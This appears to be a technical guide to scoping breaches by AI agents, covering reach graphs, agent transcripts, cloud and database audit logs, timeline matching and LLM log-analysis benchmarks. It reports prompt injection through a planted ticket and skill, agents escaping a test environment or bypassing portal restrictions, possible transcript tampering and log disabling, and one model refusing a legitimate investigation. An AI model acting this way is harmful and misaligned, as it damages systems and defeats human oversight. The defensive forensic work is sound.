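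### Measurements of what agents can do

Sometimes the loop ends after one round because the agent already has everything it needs to do serious damage. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security vendor Eve Security, which the Cloud Security Alliance republished. A developer asked the coding tool Cursor to implement the fix in a ticket. The agent read the ticket and loaded a skill, a reusable set of instructions, that the team used for handling tickets. The skill told it to drop a database table called `insurance_claims`, and the agent did so using a database connector it already had.

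This was a controlled demonstration, and Eve Security sells a product meant to prevent such actions, but the demonstration still shows how to draw the graph. The agent never stole or discovered a credential. A responder who started from the agent's connectors would have included the database in the first round, while one who started from its job description, closing tickets, would have left it out. *MCP-38* (2026) makes the general point that somebody who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools.

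Researchers have begun to measure how large that combination is. *CreepScope* (2026) separates the authority an agent has been granted, what it can reach through active credentials and what it exercises. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give an example using GitHub, the code-hosting service. A coding assistant with a broad access token gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. It can use them in every repository its user can access, but it needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository.

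Other studies examine the add-ons that give agents these abilities. Many of these add-ons use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources. Those figures describe what the code can call, much of which may be necessary. *SkillScope* (2026) comes closer to measuring excess, confirming that 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or nearly 10%, did more than their task required. The retailer can use such figures to decide which add-ons to inspect first, but it still has to read its own agent's permissions.

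### Where the graph gives the wrong answer

Reach overstates harm because an intruder rarely accesses most of what it can reach. The refund agent had 40 minutes, and nothing in the graph shows that it opened any of the 81,000 items other than the planted ticket. Permissions go mostly unused. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a 2023 vendor analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions.

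But that figure mostly describes people and conventional software doing their usual work, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about an agent. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents commonly pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and do so more often after a tool fails temporarily. Telling agents how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. It reduced such choices by up to 19.3 percentage points in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026). An attacker's instructions may also direct the agent to seek access it never normally uses.

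Errors that underestimate reach are more dangerous. The agent may have found a credential outside every system on the graph. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. If the agent could browse the web, responders should search public code for their own company's keys and add any they find to the graph, but they have little hope of listing every other company's keys.

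A graph of what an agent could reach can't include edges that depend on unknown software flaws. Microsoft warns that its graph covers only known attack techniques. The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026 show why this matters for agents, since a graph based on the environment's intended limits would have included nothing outside it.

Shared storage can also connect agents that have no permissions in common. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes tests in which one agent writes a configuration review containing credentials to a shared workspace, and a second agent acquires them by reading the review when it starts up. Similarly, if the refund agent can write to a folder that a finance agent reads, it can leave instructions that the finance agent may carry out with its own permissions. Parisel therefore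 draws an edge wherever one agent can write to something another can read, and keeps it if its score passes a threshold the company sets. He warns that such an edge shows exposure but doesn't prove that anything flowed along it. With many agents and a low threshold, the graph could soon connect nearly everything, so these edges need their own label.

Finally, the owners may have no record of a connection, or each may have only half of the record. At the retailer, finance knows what the payment key opens but may not know that somebody saved a copy in file storage. The cloud platform team can find the file but can't tell from the key what it permits. PocketOS had the same problem with its token. The retailer's two teams have to combine what they know before either can trace the route from the refund agent to the 8,000 payments.

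## What each system's records can prove

The refund agent could reach 81,000 items, and two kinds of record can show which of them it opened. The transcript is the agent-side record of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. An audit log is a record that a target system keeps independently of the agent. The retailer can probably read its agent's transcript immediately, but it has to ask each system owner for an audit log, and some owners may not have one.

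### What an agent leaves on its own machine

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what investigators can recover from OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can run commands, edit files and control a web browser.

The researchers installed OpenClaw on a virtual Linux machine and carried out a series of actions, from setting it up to giving it ordinary requests. After each action, they copied the whole disk and compared it with the previous copy to see which files had been created, deleted, renamed or changed. They also read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it stores things, and checked what they recovered against what they had typed. They didn't examine the machine's memory or network traffic, so an investigator might recover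 more than they did.

They sort the evidence into five groups:

- Reasoning and cognition covers the model's reasoning, as far as the model's provider releases it.
- Identity and configuration covers the agent's model, instructions, tools, permissions and credentials.
- Knowledge and recall covers the notes and memories the agent has built up while running.
- Communication and I/O covers the messages and files that people and the agent exchanged.
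- Actions and effects covers tool calls, their results, scheduled tasks and the runs of sub-agents.

Tool calls matter most for scoping. OpenClaw keeps a transcript file for each session and records every tool call in it as a pair of entries. The first entry gives the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. The second repeats the identifier and gives the output, the time and whether the call failed. If the agent opened a file, the transcript holds both the request and the text returned. Audit logs rarely include that text, so the transcript is usually the best evidence of what the agent learned. It's also another copy of the exposed data, so responders have to protect it.

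A sub-agent's work is recorded in its own transcript, which a responder can find using the session identifier in the main agent's transcript. The main agent's transcript also contains the call that started the sub-agent, the task and a summary of the result. OpenClaw may remove the sub-agent from its session index when the work is done, but the sub-agent's transcript often stays on disk. The task appears in that transcript as a message from the "user", although the main agent wrote it. If the retailer's platform labels messages in the same way, a responder who opens only the transcript of `lookup-agent` could blame Dana for instructions that came from the refund agent.

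Other evidence disappears quickly:

- OpenClaw has a separate register of sub-agent runs. Depending on the settings, it removes an entry as soon as the run ends or after a delay, by default 60 minutes from the entry's creation.
- It deletes its runtime logs once they are 24 hours old. The deletion happens when the program starts or when somebody changes the logging settings, so a responder who restarts the agent two days after an incident can destroy them.
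- It never permanently stores the exact text that the model received at each step. Investigators have to estimate it from the transcript and from files that may have changed since.

Deleting a session in OpenClaw renames the transcript and removes it from the index, but leaves its contents in place.

The runtime logs are worth saving because they carry the same tool-call identifiers as the transcript, so a call that appears only in the logs suggests that somebody edited the transcript. Tampering is a realistic worry when an agent can run commands on the machine that stores its transcript. Investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident reported attempts to spoof or alter transcript evidence, according to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026). Responders should copy the transcript to another machine early and record a cryptographic hash of it. The hash will show whether anyone changes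 the copy later, but a hash taken after the breach can't show that the original was intact. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends storing everything the model receives in a tamper-proof format as the agent runs, but adds that keeping the volume manageable needs more research.

Some agents leave less evidence behind than OpenClaw. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with an earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building systems of several agents. That study recovered no structured record of tool calls, partly because it hadn't treated such records as a category of evidence and partly because AutoGen had been phasing out its runtime logging. A company can easily find out what records its own agent leaves by running it on a harmless task and checking the disk afterwards.

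### How access to the model changes an investigation

When a company runs an agent, the model often stays with the provider. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) organises the investigation around what the investigator can access. It describes four phases (collection, preservation, analysis and reporting) and what each allows with full, partial or no access to the model's internals.

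They illustrate it with an invented financial firm, whose AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorized transaction. Three parties investigate:

| Access | Investigator | Evidence within reach | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ("white-box") | The model's provider | Weights, training data and configuration, plus logs | Poisoned training examples caused the steering (high confidence) |
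| Partial ("grey-box") | The firm running the assistant | Prompts, logs, tool calls and stored documents | How the behaviour played out in the firm's systems (medium confidence) |
| None ("black-box") | An outside regulator | Inputs, outputs and timing | The assistant behaved harmfully, for reasons the regulator can't separate (low confidence) |

By the time the regulator investigates, the provider has updated the model, which further weakens the regulator's position. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the field lacks what they call model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and stored data that produced it.

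The confidence levels in this example mostly concern why the assistant misbehaved, and the order is different for blast radius. A model's weights are fixed before deployment, so they contain no record of which files an agent later opened. The retailer, which has the tool calls and the system owners' audit logs, can determine this better than a provider that has only the weights. The retailer should still ask whether the provider keeps logs of the requests it received, since those could replace a missing transcript or show that one was altered.

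Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose collecting evidence in order of how quickly it disappears, starting with the shortest-lived evidence the investigator can reach. Their list begins with the working memory of the chips running the model, the text assembled for the model, traffic in transit and the host machine's memory. It continues with logs, the document stores the agent searches, the agent's saved tool calls and memories, the model's weights and finally the training data. OpenClaw fits this order fairly well, since its runtime logs last about a day and its transcripts last much longer.

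The shortest-lived evidence is usually available only if somebody set up recording before the incident. Recovering the chips' memory is "largely aspirational" even with that preparation. Nobody has tested the full process on a set of real investigations, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun present it as an initial framework. The retailer can still act on the middle of the list immediately by saving the agent's logs and the documents it could search before anyone cleans up the systems.

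### What the target systems log

A target system logs what its owner configured it to log. If the owner never changed the settings, the product's documentation describes what it logs by default. The defaults below come from *Logging data events* and related pages by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, and the database manuals for MySQL (*The Binary Log*) and PostgreSQL (the logging chapter). The rows on the agent's own records describe OpenClaw.

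| Record | Proves reads? | Proves writes? | Shows content? | On by default? | Kept by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcript | Shows the call and what came back | Shows the call and the tool's reply | Yes | Yes | Stays on disk even if a user deletes the session |
| Agent runtime log | Shows that a tool ran | Shows that a tool ran | Little | Yes | 24 hours |
| Database change log (MySQL binary log) | No | Yes | The change | Yes | 30 days |
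| Database statement log (MySQL, PostgreSQL) | Shows the query, not the rows returned | Shows the statement, not always its outcome | Query text | No | Owner decides |
| Cloud administration log | No | Only changes to settings and permissions | The setting | Yes | AWS 90 days, Google Cloud 400 days |
| Cloud data-access log | Yes | Yes | Usually just the item's name | No, except for Google's BigQuery | Google Cloud 30 days; on AWS the owner decides |
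| Storage access log (Amazon S3) | Most of them | Most of them | Just the item's name | No | Owner decides |
| Network flow records | No | No | No, only addresses, times and volumes | Varies | Varies |
| Application logs | If the developer chose to log them | If the developer chose to log them | Varies | Varies | Google Cloud 30 days |

### Why writes are easier to prove than reads

MySQL's binary log records changes to data but not queries that only read it, because other servers use the log to keep their copies up to date and administrators replay it after restoring a backup. The owner can record reads in the general query log, but it is off by default, according to Oracle's *MySQL 8.0 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.0*.

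Even without a log, the database team can find writes, but not reads, by comparing the orders table with last night's backup and looking for changes that no employee or program should have made.

Reads also cost more to log because there are so many of them. Google Cloud says it leaves data-access logs off by default because of their volume, and it may charge for them. AWS also charges extra, and an owner has to turn the logging on for each type of resource. The default log for S3, the AWS file storage service, covers actions on a whole storage area (a "bucket"), such as creating it or changing its access policy, but omits requests for the files inside, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. An owner can also save money by logging only writes.

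By default, PostgreSQL doesn't log statements or successful connections. Its default log lines begin with the time and a process number but no account name, so a database team that turned on only statement logging couldn't tell from the log which account sent each query. The retailer's team must have added the account name, or it couldn't list what `orders-svc` did.

A query log records what the agent asked for, such as "all orders over £200 since March", but not which customers were in the results. The transcript may contain the results. If it doesn't, the team has to restore a copy of the database as it stood at the time and rerun the query.

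What a system records also depends on how the agent reached it. An agent can call Google Cloud services through MCP servers that Google Cloud runs. These calls go into the data-access logs, so an owner who never enabled those logs has no record of the calls. Resources the owner has made public produce no audit logs either.

As a fallback, investigators can use network flow records, which show when two machines exchanged data and how much, but not what the data was. These records are most useful for setting an upper limit on how many files the agent fetched. If every file in a store is 2 MB and the agent's machine received 40 MB from it, the agent fetched at most about 20 whole files, assuming that nothing compressed them on the way. The flow record doesn't show which files those were, so any file in the store could be among them.

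### Logs with holes in them

S3's server access log can be incomplete even when it is switched on, because AWS delivers its records on a "best-effort" basis. Records are rarely lost, but one can arrive long after the request or never. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". If logging is switched on during a breach, it may miss some requests for about the first hour, and it can't recover earlier ones.

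Database logs have similar gaps. pgAudit, an add-on that gives PostgreSQL more detailed audit logs, doesn't guarantee an entry for every completed transaction. A crash or a full disk can cause it to lose entries for changes that the database kept, according to pgAudit's *Caveats*.

In *Doc update proposal for the note on log_statement*, Bauman (2025) asked PostgreSQL's developers to warn users that statement logging is best-effort, since many companies rely on it for security and legal purposes. Two developers objected to the term. One of them, Momjian, explained that PostgreSQL logs a statement when it starts to run it, so an entry can exist for a statement that never took effect. Bauman also traced through the code and found that PostgreSQL carries on when it fails to write a log line. The manual used to describe the log collector as "designed to never lose messages". In August 2026 the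 project accepted a rewording from Bauman (2026), and the manual now notes that messages can go missing after a crash, a power loss or a write error.

For most breaches, these gaps in the logs are small, and a log that may lack a line or two is still worth using. The gaps matter when a company wants to state that something did not happen.

An agent with enough access can also deliberately leave gaps in a log. In MySQL, a user with sufficient privileges can turn off binary logging for their own statements. If `orders-svc` had those privileges and used them, the missing entries would look like inactivity, and the database team would have to compare the data with a backup to find the changes.

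### Attempts, effects and explanations

A transcript shows what the agent asked its tools to do and what they returned, which can differ from what happened in the target system. If the agent sends a refund request and the connection times out, the transcript shows a failure, but the payment company may have received the request and paid the money. A transcript can also show a success when a service accepts a request and later rejects it.

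A single tool call can also do much more than the transcript shows. If the agent runs a script that copies a folder, the transcript contains one command, but the storage system may have served hundreds of files. A program the agent started in the background can keep running after the transcript ends, and anyone who obtained the agent's credential can use it without going through the agent. These actions would be missing from the transcript, but a complete audit log would include them because the target system logs requests wherever they come from.

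Responders generally use the transcript to establish what the agent attempted and the audit log to establish what changed. But PostgreSQL's statement log also records attempts. Momjian suggested using `log_min_duration_statement=0` instead, which writes the entry when the query finishes. MySQL's binary log can also contain a deletion that matched no rows, depending on its format. Responders therefore need to know what event causes each system to write an entry.

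If a transaction fails and the database cancels it, the changes disappear, but the agent has already received any data it read. Johnston, another PostgreSQL developer in the same discussion, pointed out that a query returns its results whether or not the transaction is later cancelled. Investigators can therefore take cancelled writes off the list of changes, but the reads stay in the confirmed scope.

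An agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence, because the model writes it from whatever text it has at the time rather than looking up a memory of its earlier actions. If that text includes the transcript, responders can read the transcript themselves. If it includes only a summary, as happens when a session grows too long for the model to take in, the model may fill the gaps with guesses. The text may also contain the attacker's planted ticket, which could still influence the answer.

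Reasoning saved at the time of the action is somewhat better evidence. OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning the provider sends, but the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini now send summaries instead of the full text. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful, but they also cite research in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. If a summary shows that the agent considered opening a file, that is a good reason to check the file, but a file can't be ruled out just because the summary doesn't mention it.

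Responders also can't establish what the agent did by rerunning it on the same ticket. Gruber and Hilgert could not get OpenClaw to behave identically twice, even with every condition they could control held fixed. When asked for a reminder, it might create a scheduled job or edit a file of periodic tasks. Runs differ because the model's output has a random element, the text it receives varies slightly, and outside services return different answers. If the agent opened the key file in a rerun, that would show that the attack can work but not that it worked that morning.

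The user may not know much either. Depending on the model's provider, OpenClaw can hide tool calls and reasoning from the chat, so the user sees only the final reply. If the retailer's agent works the same way, Dana can tell responders what she asked for, but perhaps nothing about what the agent did.

### What the retailer can prove about its 3,000 files

The cloud platform team had set its file storage to log uploads and deletions, but not reads. The log can therefore help establish what `refund-agent` changed. The only direct evidence of what the agent read is the transcript, which lists 12 files.

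The confirmed scope for reading is at most 12 files. Responders have to check the result of each of the 12 calls. If a call returned the file's text, that is evidence that the agent read the file. An error is evidence only of an attempt, and a missing result leaves the question open. If all 12 calls returned text and nobody has reason to doubt the transcript, the confirmed scope is 12.

The possible scope is all 3,000 files, because the agent had permission to open every one and the storage system has no record that rules any of them out. The retailer can truthfully state that it has no evidence that the agent read the other 2,988, but this is easy to confuse with having evidence that the agent didn't read them, especially after a press office has edited the draft. The retailer doesn't have that evidence, and without it can't justify telling the people named in those files that they weren't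 affected.

An empty search result becomes evidence of no access only under certain conditions:

- The log covered reads of those particular files for the whole period, which lasts until the credential stopped working.
- The search included every name the agent could have used.
- The entries hadn't expired before anybody looked.
- The person searching had permission to see them. In Google Cloud, someone with only the basic log-viewing role can't see the data-access logs in their default location, so their search comes back empty whatever the agent did.
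- The log is reliable enough for the claim, and the agent couldn't have altered it or switched it off.

When someone else discovers a breach, the most likely problem with the system owner's logs is that they have expired. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around the access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened files that weren't public. Services Australia, the agency affected, did not hear about it until September 10, 84 days later, according to Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*. Google Cloud's data-access logs and MySQL's binary logs are kept for 30 days by default, so if the portal had used either with that setting, the entries would have been deleted by mid-July. Any entries in AWS's history of administrative events, which goes back 90 days, would have had six days left. An owner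 who learns of a breach should stop the automatic deletion of logs before doing anything slower.

The transcript lists only 12 files, but whether that narrows the possible scope depends on how the agent could reach the storage. If its only route was a tool that opens one named file per call, with a separate process holding the credential, then a complete transcript of 12 calls is good evidence that the agent opened nothing else. If the agent could run its own commands or see the credential, the transcript can't support that conclusion. The retailer hasn't established which kind of access the agent had, so the figure stays at 3,000.

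The file containing the payment key is one of the 3,000. If it's among the 12, responders should assume the agent had the key, but they can't rule it out even if the file isn't among them. The payment company logs requests under `finance-integration`, so responders can learn whether anybody issued refunds with the key without knowing whether the agent had it. If that log is complete and every request up to the moment finance revoked the key was the retailer's own, nobody used the key to take money.

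## Joining the records of different owners into one timeline

The retailer has a transcript of what the refund agent asked for, and some system owners have logs of what their systems did. To combine these records, responders have to work out which entries describe the same action. They often need more than one record to establish that an action happened. For example, one log entry may show that process 4120 created a file, while only a separate entry shows which program process 4120 was. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 56 simulated intrusions from published attack reports and found that 70.1% of the provable actions took at least two records to prove.

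### The procedure

1. Preserve the records, starting with whichever expires soonest. When Wang and colleagues applied retention limits to their simulated logs, the share of attack actions that anyone could still prove fell from 97.3% to 65.3%. The copies will pass between companies, so responders should hash each one and note who handled it.
2. Put times and names on a common basis. This means converting every time to UTC, correcting for clocks that run fast or slow, and marking which account names the agent used or could have used. Responders should keep the original values next to the converted ones in case a conversion turns out to be wrong.
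3. Match entries on correlation keys. A correlation key is a value that appears in two records and shows that they describe the same action, such as a request identifier.
4. Match the remaining entries on time and content, such as the text of a query, the network address it came from and the number of rows it returned.
5. List what is left over on both sides. A log entry with no counterpart in the transcript may be something the agent did by another route, or somebody else's work. A tool call with no log entry may be a request that never arrived, a gap in the log, or a sign that the responders searched for the wrong name or time.

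Responders can use the exact matches to measure clock errors. For each matched pair $i$, they subtract the transcript's time from the log's and take the median:

$$\hat{\delta} = \text{median}_i\left(t_i^{\text{log}} - t_i^{\text{transcript}}\right)$$

If $\hat{\delta}$ is minus four minutes, the log's clock is about four minutes behind the transcript's, and responders add four minutes to every time in the log. Each log entry should then fall between the agent's call and the return of the result. That interval may be less than a second, so the corrected times are much better than the uncorrected ones for matching log entries to calls.

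Recorded times can disagree even in a planned exercise. OpTC is a large public set of logs from simulated attacks, which the US defence research agency DARPA released with a written timeline. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found that the timeline often differed from the logs by several seconds. They had to search around each stated time for other identifiers, including file names, process numbers, network addresses and account names. One of their 20-second samples contains 7,931 entries, so time alone would not have been enough to find the right ones.

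Even when records from different owners match, they may reveal little about what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a log records an action at all from whether it keeps enough detail for someone to reconstruct the action. A query log that leaves out arguments and results shows that a query ran but lacks the detail needed to reconstruct it.

### Trace identifiers and where they stop

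Matching is easiest when every system logs the same identifier for the same piece of work. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a header for this purpose that programs attach to web requests:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The `00` is the version. The long value is the trace ID, which stays the same as one request leads to others. The shorter value identifies the step that sent this request, and each system replaces it with its own before passing the request on. The final `01` means the sender may have recorded the trace.

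If the refund agent started a trace when it opened a ticket, and every system logged the trace ID, responders could find everything that followed with a single search. But a trace ID doesn't authenticate anyone, and a program can omit it or copy one from another request, so responders still need to check the account and the content.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides software for recording traces and standard names for the data in them. Its conventions for generative AI describe one record for running an agent and another for each tool the agent uses, with fields for the agent, the conversation and the individual tool call. Investigators can use these fields to connect a model's decision to the resulting request. The conventions leave out prompts and tool arguments by default because they may be sensitive, so a company has to turn on recording of both to get enough detail to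 reconstruct an action.

Database connections usually don't carry web headers, but a tool can instead add the trace ID to each query as a comment, which then appears in the database's statement log. A script that the agent writes for itself probably won't add the ID.

The trace often ends at an outside vendor. The ticketing vendor, for example, may ignore the header. The standard also lets a service at the edge of a secure network discard the incoming trace ID and start a new trace, to protect itself from misleading or excessive trace data sent by outsiders. Even a vendor that keeps the ID may store it in an internal monitoring system and leave it out of the audit log that customers can download. Many companies record only a sample of traces because they mostly use them to find slow or broken requests.

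A practical alternative is to save the identifier that the vendor assigns to each request. Amazon S3, for example, returns a request ID with each response and writes the same ID in its access log. If the agent's tools save these IDs, the retailer can ask a vendor about particular requests, even if the vendor doesn't support Trace Context.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations. This is sensible because that software handles both the tool call and the vendor's response, but its operator can't make a vendor log anything. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes linking an agent's records so that an auditor can tell exactly which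 ones are missing. This would help with the remaining gaps, but only in systems that adopt the design.

### The retailer's 35 database statements

The database team searches its log for `orders-svc` between 10:00 and 10:40 and finds 35 statements.

| Statements | How the team matched them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 reads and 2 writes | The agent's order tool added a call identifier that also appears in the transcript | The agent's |
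| 6 reads | No identifier, but the same text as a query in the transcript, run between the call and its result | The agent's |
| 3 reads | The reporting job's own log lists them in its 10:00 run | The job's |
| 2 reads | No match | Unexplained |

The agent's 28 reads returned the records of 1,200 different customers, and its 2 writes changed 10 orders. The team reruns the 2 unexplained reads on a restored copy of the database, and they return the records of 400 other customers. The confirmed scope for reading is therefore 1,200 customers and the possible scope is 1,600, both far below the agent's reach of 50,000.

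The unexplained reads may have come from a script the agent ran, an employee using the account by hand, or somebody with a copy of the credential. The team also may not have found all the transcripts. Gruber and Hilgert describe how a scheduled job in OpenClaw can run in a separate session with its own file, so its actions don't appear in the main transcript. If the retailer finds both queries and their results in such a file, the confirmed scope rises to 1,600. If an employee can show that they ran both queries for ordinary work, the possible scope falls to 1,200.

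These figures depend on having every record, with the clocks corrected:

| Situation | Statements found | Confirmed scope | Possible scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records, clocks corrected | 35 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Database clock four minutes slow, not corrected | 30 | 1,200 | 1,200, which is wrong |
| No log from the reporting job | 35 | 1,200 | 50,000 |
| No transcript | 35 | 0 | 1,600 |
| No database statement log | None | 1,200 | 50,000 |

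The uncorrected clock is the most dangerous case because nothing looks wrong. Suppose the two unexplained reads ran at 10:02 and the agent's first query ran at 10:06. The slow clock stamps the reads 09:58, so a search starting at 10:00 misses them. The search returns exactly 30 statements, all matching the transcript, and the investigation overlooks the other 400 customers. Investigators could still notice that the reporting job due at 10:00 is missing from the results and that the timestamps in every matched pair differ by the same four minutes. Searching well beyond both ends of the period would have found the missing reads.

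Without the reporting job's log, the team can't rule out that the agent read all 50,000 customer records. The job reads them under the same account name as the agent, and nobody could show that the job sent those three queries. Without the transcript, the team can still exclude the job's queries but can't prove from the shared account name that the agent sent any of the rest. Without the statement log, the retailer is in the same position as with its 3,000 files, and the possible scope is everything the agent could reach in the database.

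### Tracing causes and effects with provenance graphs

Investigators trace how one action led to another with a provenance graph, which links processes, files, accounts and data with edges that show what influenced what. It contains only recorded events, with their times, whereas the graph used to compute reach contains everything the agent could have opened.

King and Chen introduced an influential version, BackTracker, in 2003. It recorded events inside an operating system, such as one process starting another or writing to a file. An investigator who found a suspicious file could then trace backward:

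1. Start with the file and the time at which it looked suspicious.
2. Find every earlier event that could have influenced it, such as a process writing to it.
3. Repeat for each of those processes, counting only what influenced it before it wrote to the file.

Forward tracing starts from a known cause and follows it to everything it may have influenced later. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) describes using backward and forward tracing to find an attack's root cause and its downstream effects.

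At the retailer, tracing backward from a changed order leads to a database statement, then the agent's tool call, then the tickets and files the agent had read by then, including the planted ticket. Tracing forward from that ticket leads to the agent's later queries, replies and changes. The times rule out some connections. For example, if the reporting job finished reading before the agent's first write, the altered orders can't have affected the 10:00 report.

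DARPA later funded Transparent Computing, a programme that aimed to track these relationships across every layer of software without slowing the machines down much. According to Ciocarlie and colleagues, the programme made substantial progress, but it is still hard to scale the methods, make them work in different environments and get companies to adopt them. An organisation can generate hundreds of millions of event records a day, but converting them to a graph removes much of the repetition. Anand and colleagues reduced one five-minute recording from 1,229,728 log lines to 5,198 edges.

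Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 uses machine learning to detect attacks in these graphs. Wang and colleagues, citing a 2025 re-evaluation by Bilot and colleagues, note that results depend partly on how researchers prepare the data. Ciocarlie and colleagues expect AI agents to make the graphs easier to interpret and propose extending them across companies in a supply chain. A graph that spans companies would need the shared identifiers that the retailer lacks.

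The graphs also have a long-standing problem with programs that run for a long time. Suppose the refund agent's process handles 60 tickets in a morning, reading one and replying to it before starting the next. The operating system records only that one process read 60 tickets and sent 60 replies. A cautious graph has to assume that each reply could depend on every ticket read so far, so the number of possible connections between $n$ tickets and their replies is

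$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

For 60 tickets, that comes to 1,830 dependencies, when the true number might be 60. A forward trace from one bad ticket then includes every later reply and anything that read those replies. Researchers call this dependency explosion.

One remedy is to divide a process into separate units of work. In 2017, Ma and colleagues proposed MPI, which divides a program by task, so that each tab in a web browser can be its own unit. For an agent, a natural unit is one session with the model. If each ticket starts a new session with no shared memory, the graph can keep the tickets apart. Splitting a session further is risky because the model receives the earlier text again each time it writes, so the connections between parts of the session may be real. If the agent carries a memory file between sessions, the graph also needs edges for that file.

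### How accurately language models search logs

Language models can do much of this work, but they miss evidence and include irrelevant records. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on GPT-5.5 an alert and access to the logs of simulated companies, which in one case held about 600,000 events. Across five agent designs, the agents found 82% to 88% of the network addresses, web domains and other identifiers that belonged to the attack, but only 61% to 72% of the identifiers they reported were part of it.

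The agents did worse when an insider used valid credentials. In cases of source code theft, they reached 57% to 83% of the conclusions a competent investigator should have reached. This matters for the retailer because its agent's queries also came from an authorised account.

In *APTInvestBench*, Wang and colleagues checked whether models retrieved enough records to prove each action. Across seven logging conditions, eleven models did so for an average of 44.3% of the actions that the available logs could prove. GPT-6-Astra reached 80.3% with full logs. The models' final reports cited enough evidence for an average of only 25.0% of provable actions. A responder who reads only the report could therefore think evidence is missing when the model has already retrieved it.

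Models tend to follow the alerts they receive. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) gave 23 models disk copies from compromised machines, on which most of the attacker's actions had triggered no alert. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0% for detection, but models often missed changes that left no running process or network traffic. Claude Opus 4.7 also refused to investigate one of the ten machines on safety grounds, so responders should have a second model available.

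Some failures come from the software around the model. In one case in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), the log search returned only the ten most common values and dropped the eleventh address the attacker had used. In another, raising the limit on how much text the model received increased the share of evidence it found from 27% to 98%. These limits are easy to fix once noticed, but the model's answer may not show that they applied.

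At the retailer, a model could reasonably propose matches and suggest explanations for the two leftover reads. A person or a simple program should then check each match against the original entries. The model's failure to find something shouldn't reduce the possible scope.

### Finding the step where the agent went wrong

Responders also need to know when the agent first went wrong, because that determines how far back to search. Researchers test models on a similar task called failure attribution, which involves using the transcript of a failed run to identify the step that caused the failure.

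*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models on a collection called Who&When. *DeFA* (2026) uses the same collection to test a method that follows dependencies between steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares six leading models on longer runs, and *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects even longer runs.

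| Source | Length of transcripts | Best result for the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 9 steps on average | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 29 steps on average | 39.3% |
| *DeFA* | 33 to 130 steps | 17.2% |
| Rahman and colleagues, computer use | 20 to 200 steps | 32.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, software engineering | 20 to 200 steps | 26.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 156 steps on average | 24.1% |

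The rows use different models, tasks and definitions, so length doesn't explain all of the differences. Some of the models are also at least one release behind the current ones. Still, no result in the table is accurate enough to set the starting point of a search without a person checking it. Naming the responsible agent is easier than finding the exact step. Claude Opus 5 named the agent in 82.1% of the longer Who&When transcripts but found the step in only 35.7%.

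People find the task hard too. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators read the same transcript, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases. Better training may help models more than greater size. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, that located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models they tested.

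Full transcripts also help. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy in identifying the exact step that failed fell from 30% to 17% when each agent's inputs and the description of the system were removed, leaving mostly outputs. The paper's definition of the failing step could mislead a breach investigator, though. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and didn't, the paper labels the later step as the failure. That makes sense for debugging, but an earlier agent may already have read or sent data by then. The retailer should search from the earliest step that could have gone wrong, which is when the agent opened the planted ticket.

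Responders should search successful runs as well as failed ones, because Rahman and colleagues found runs that passed their final test even though the agent had deleted data along the way.

### When an owner can't or won't share its logs

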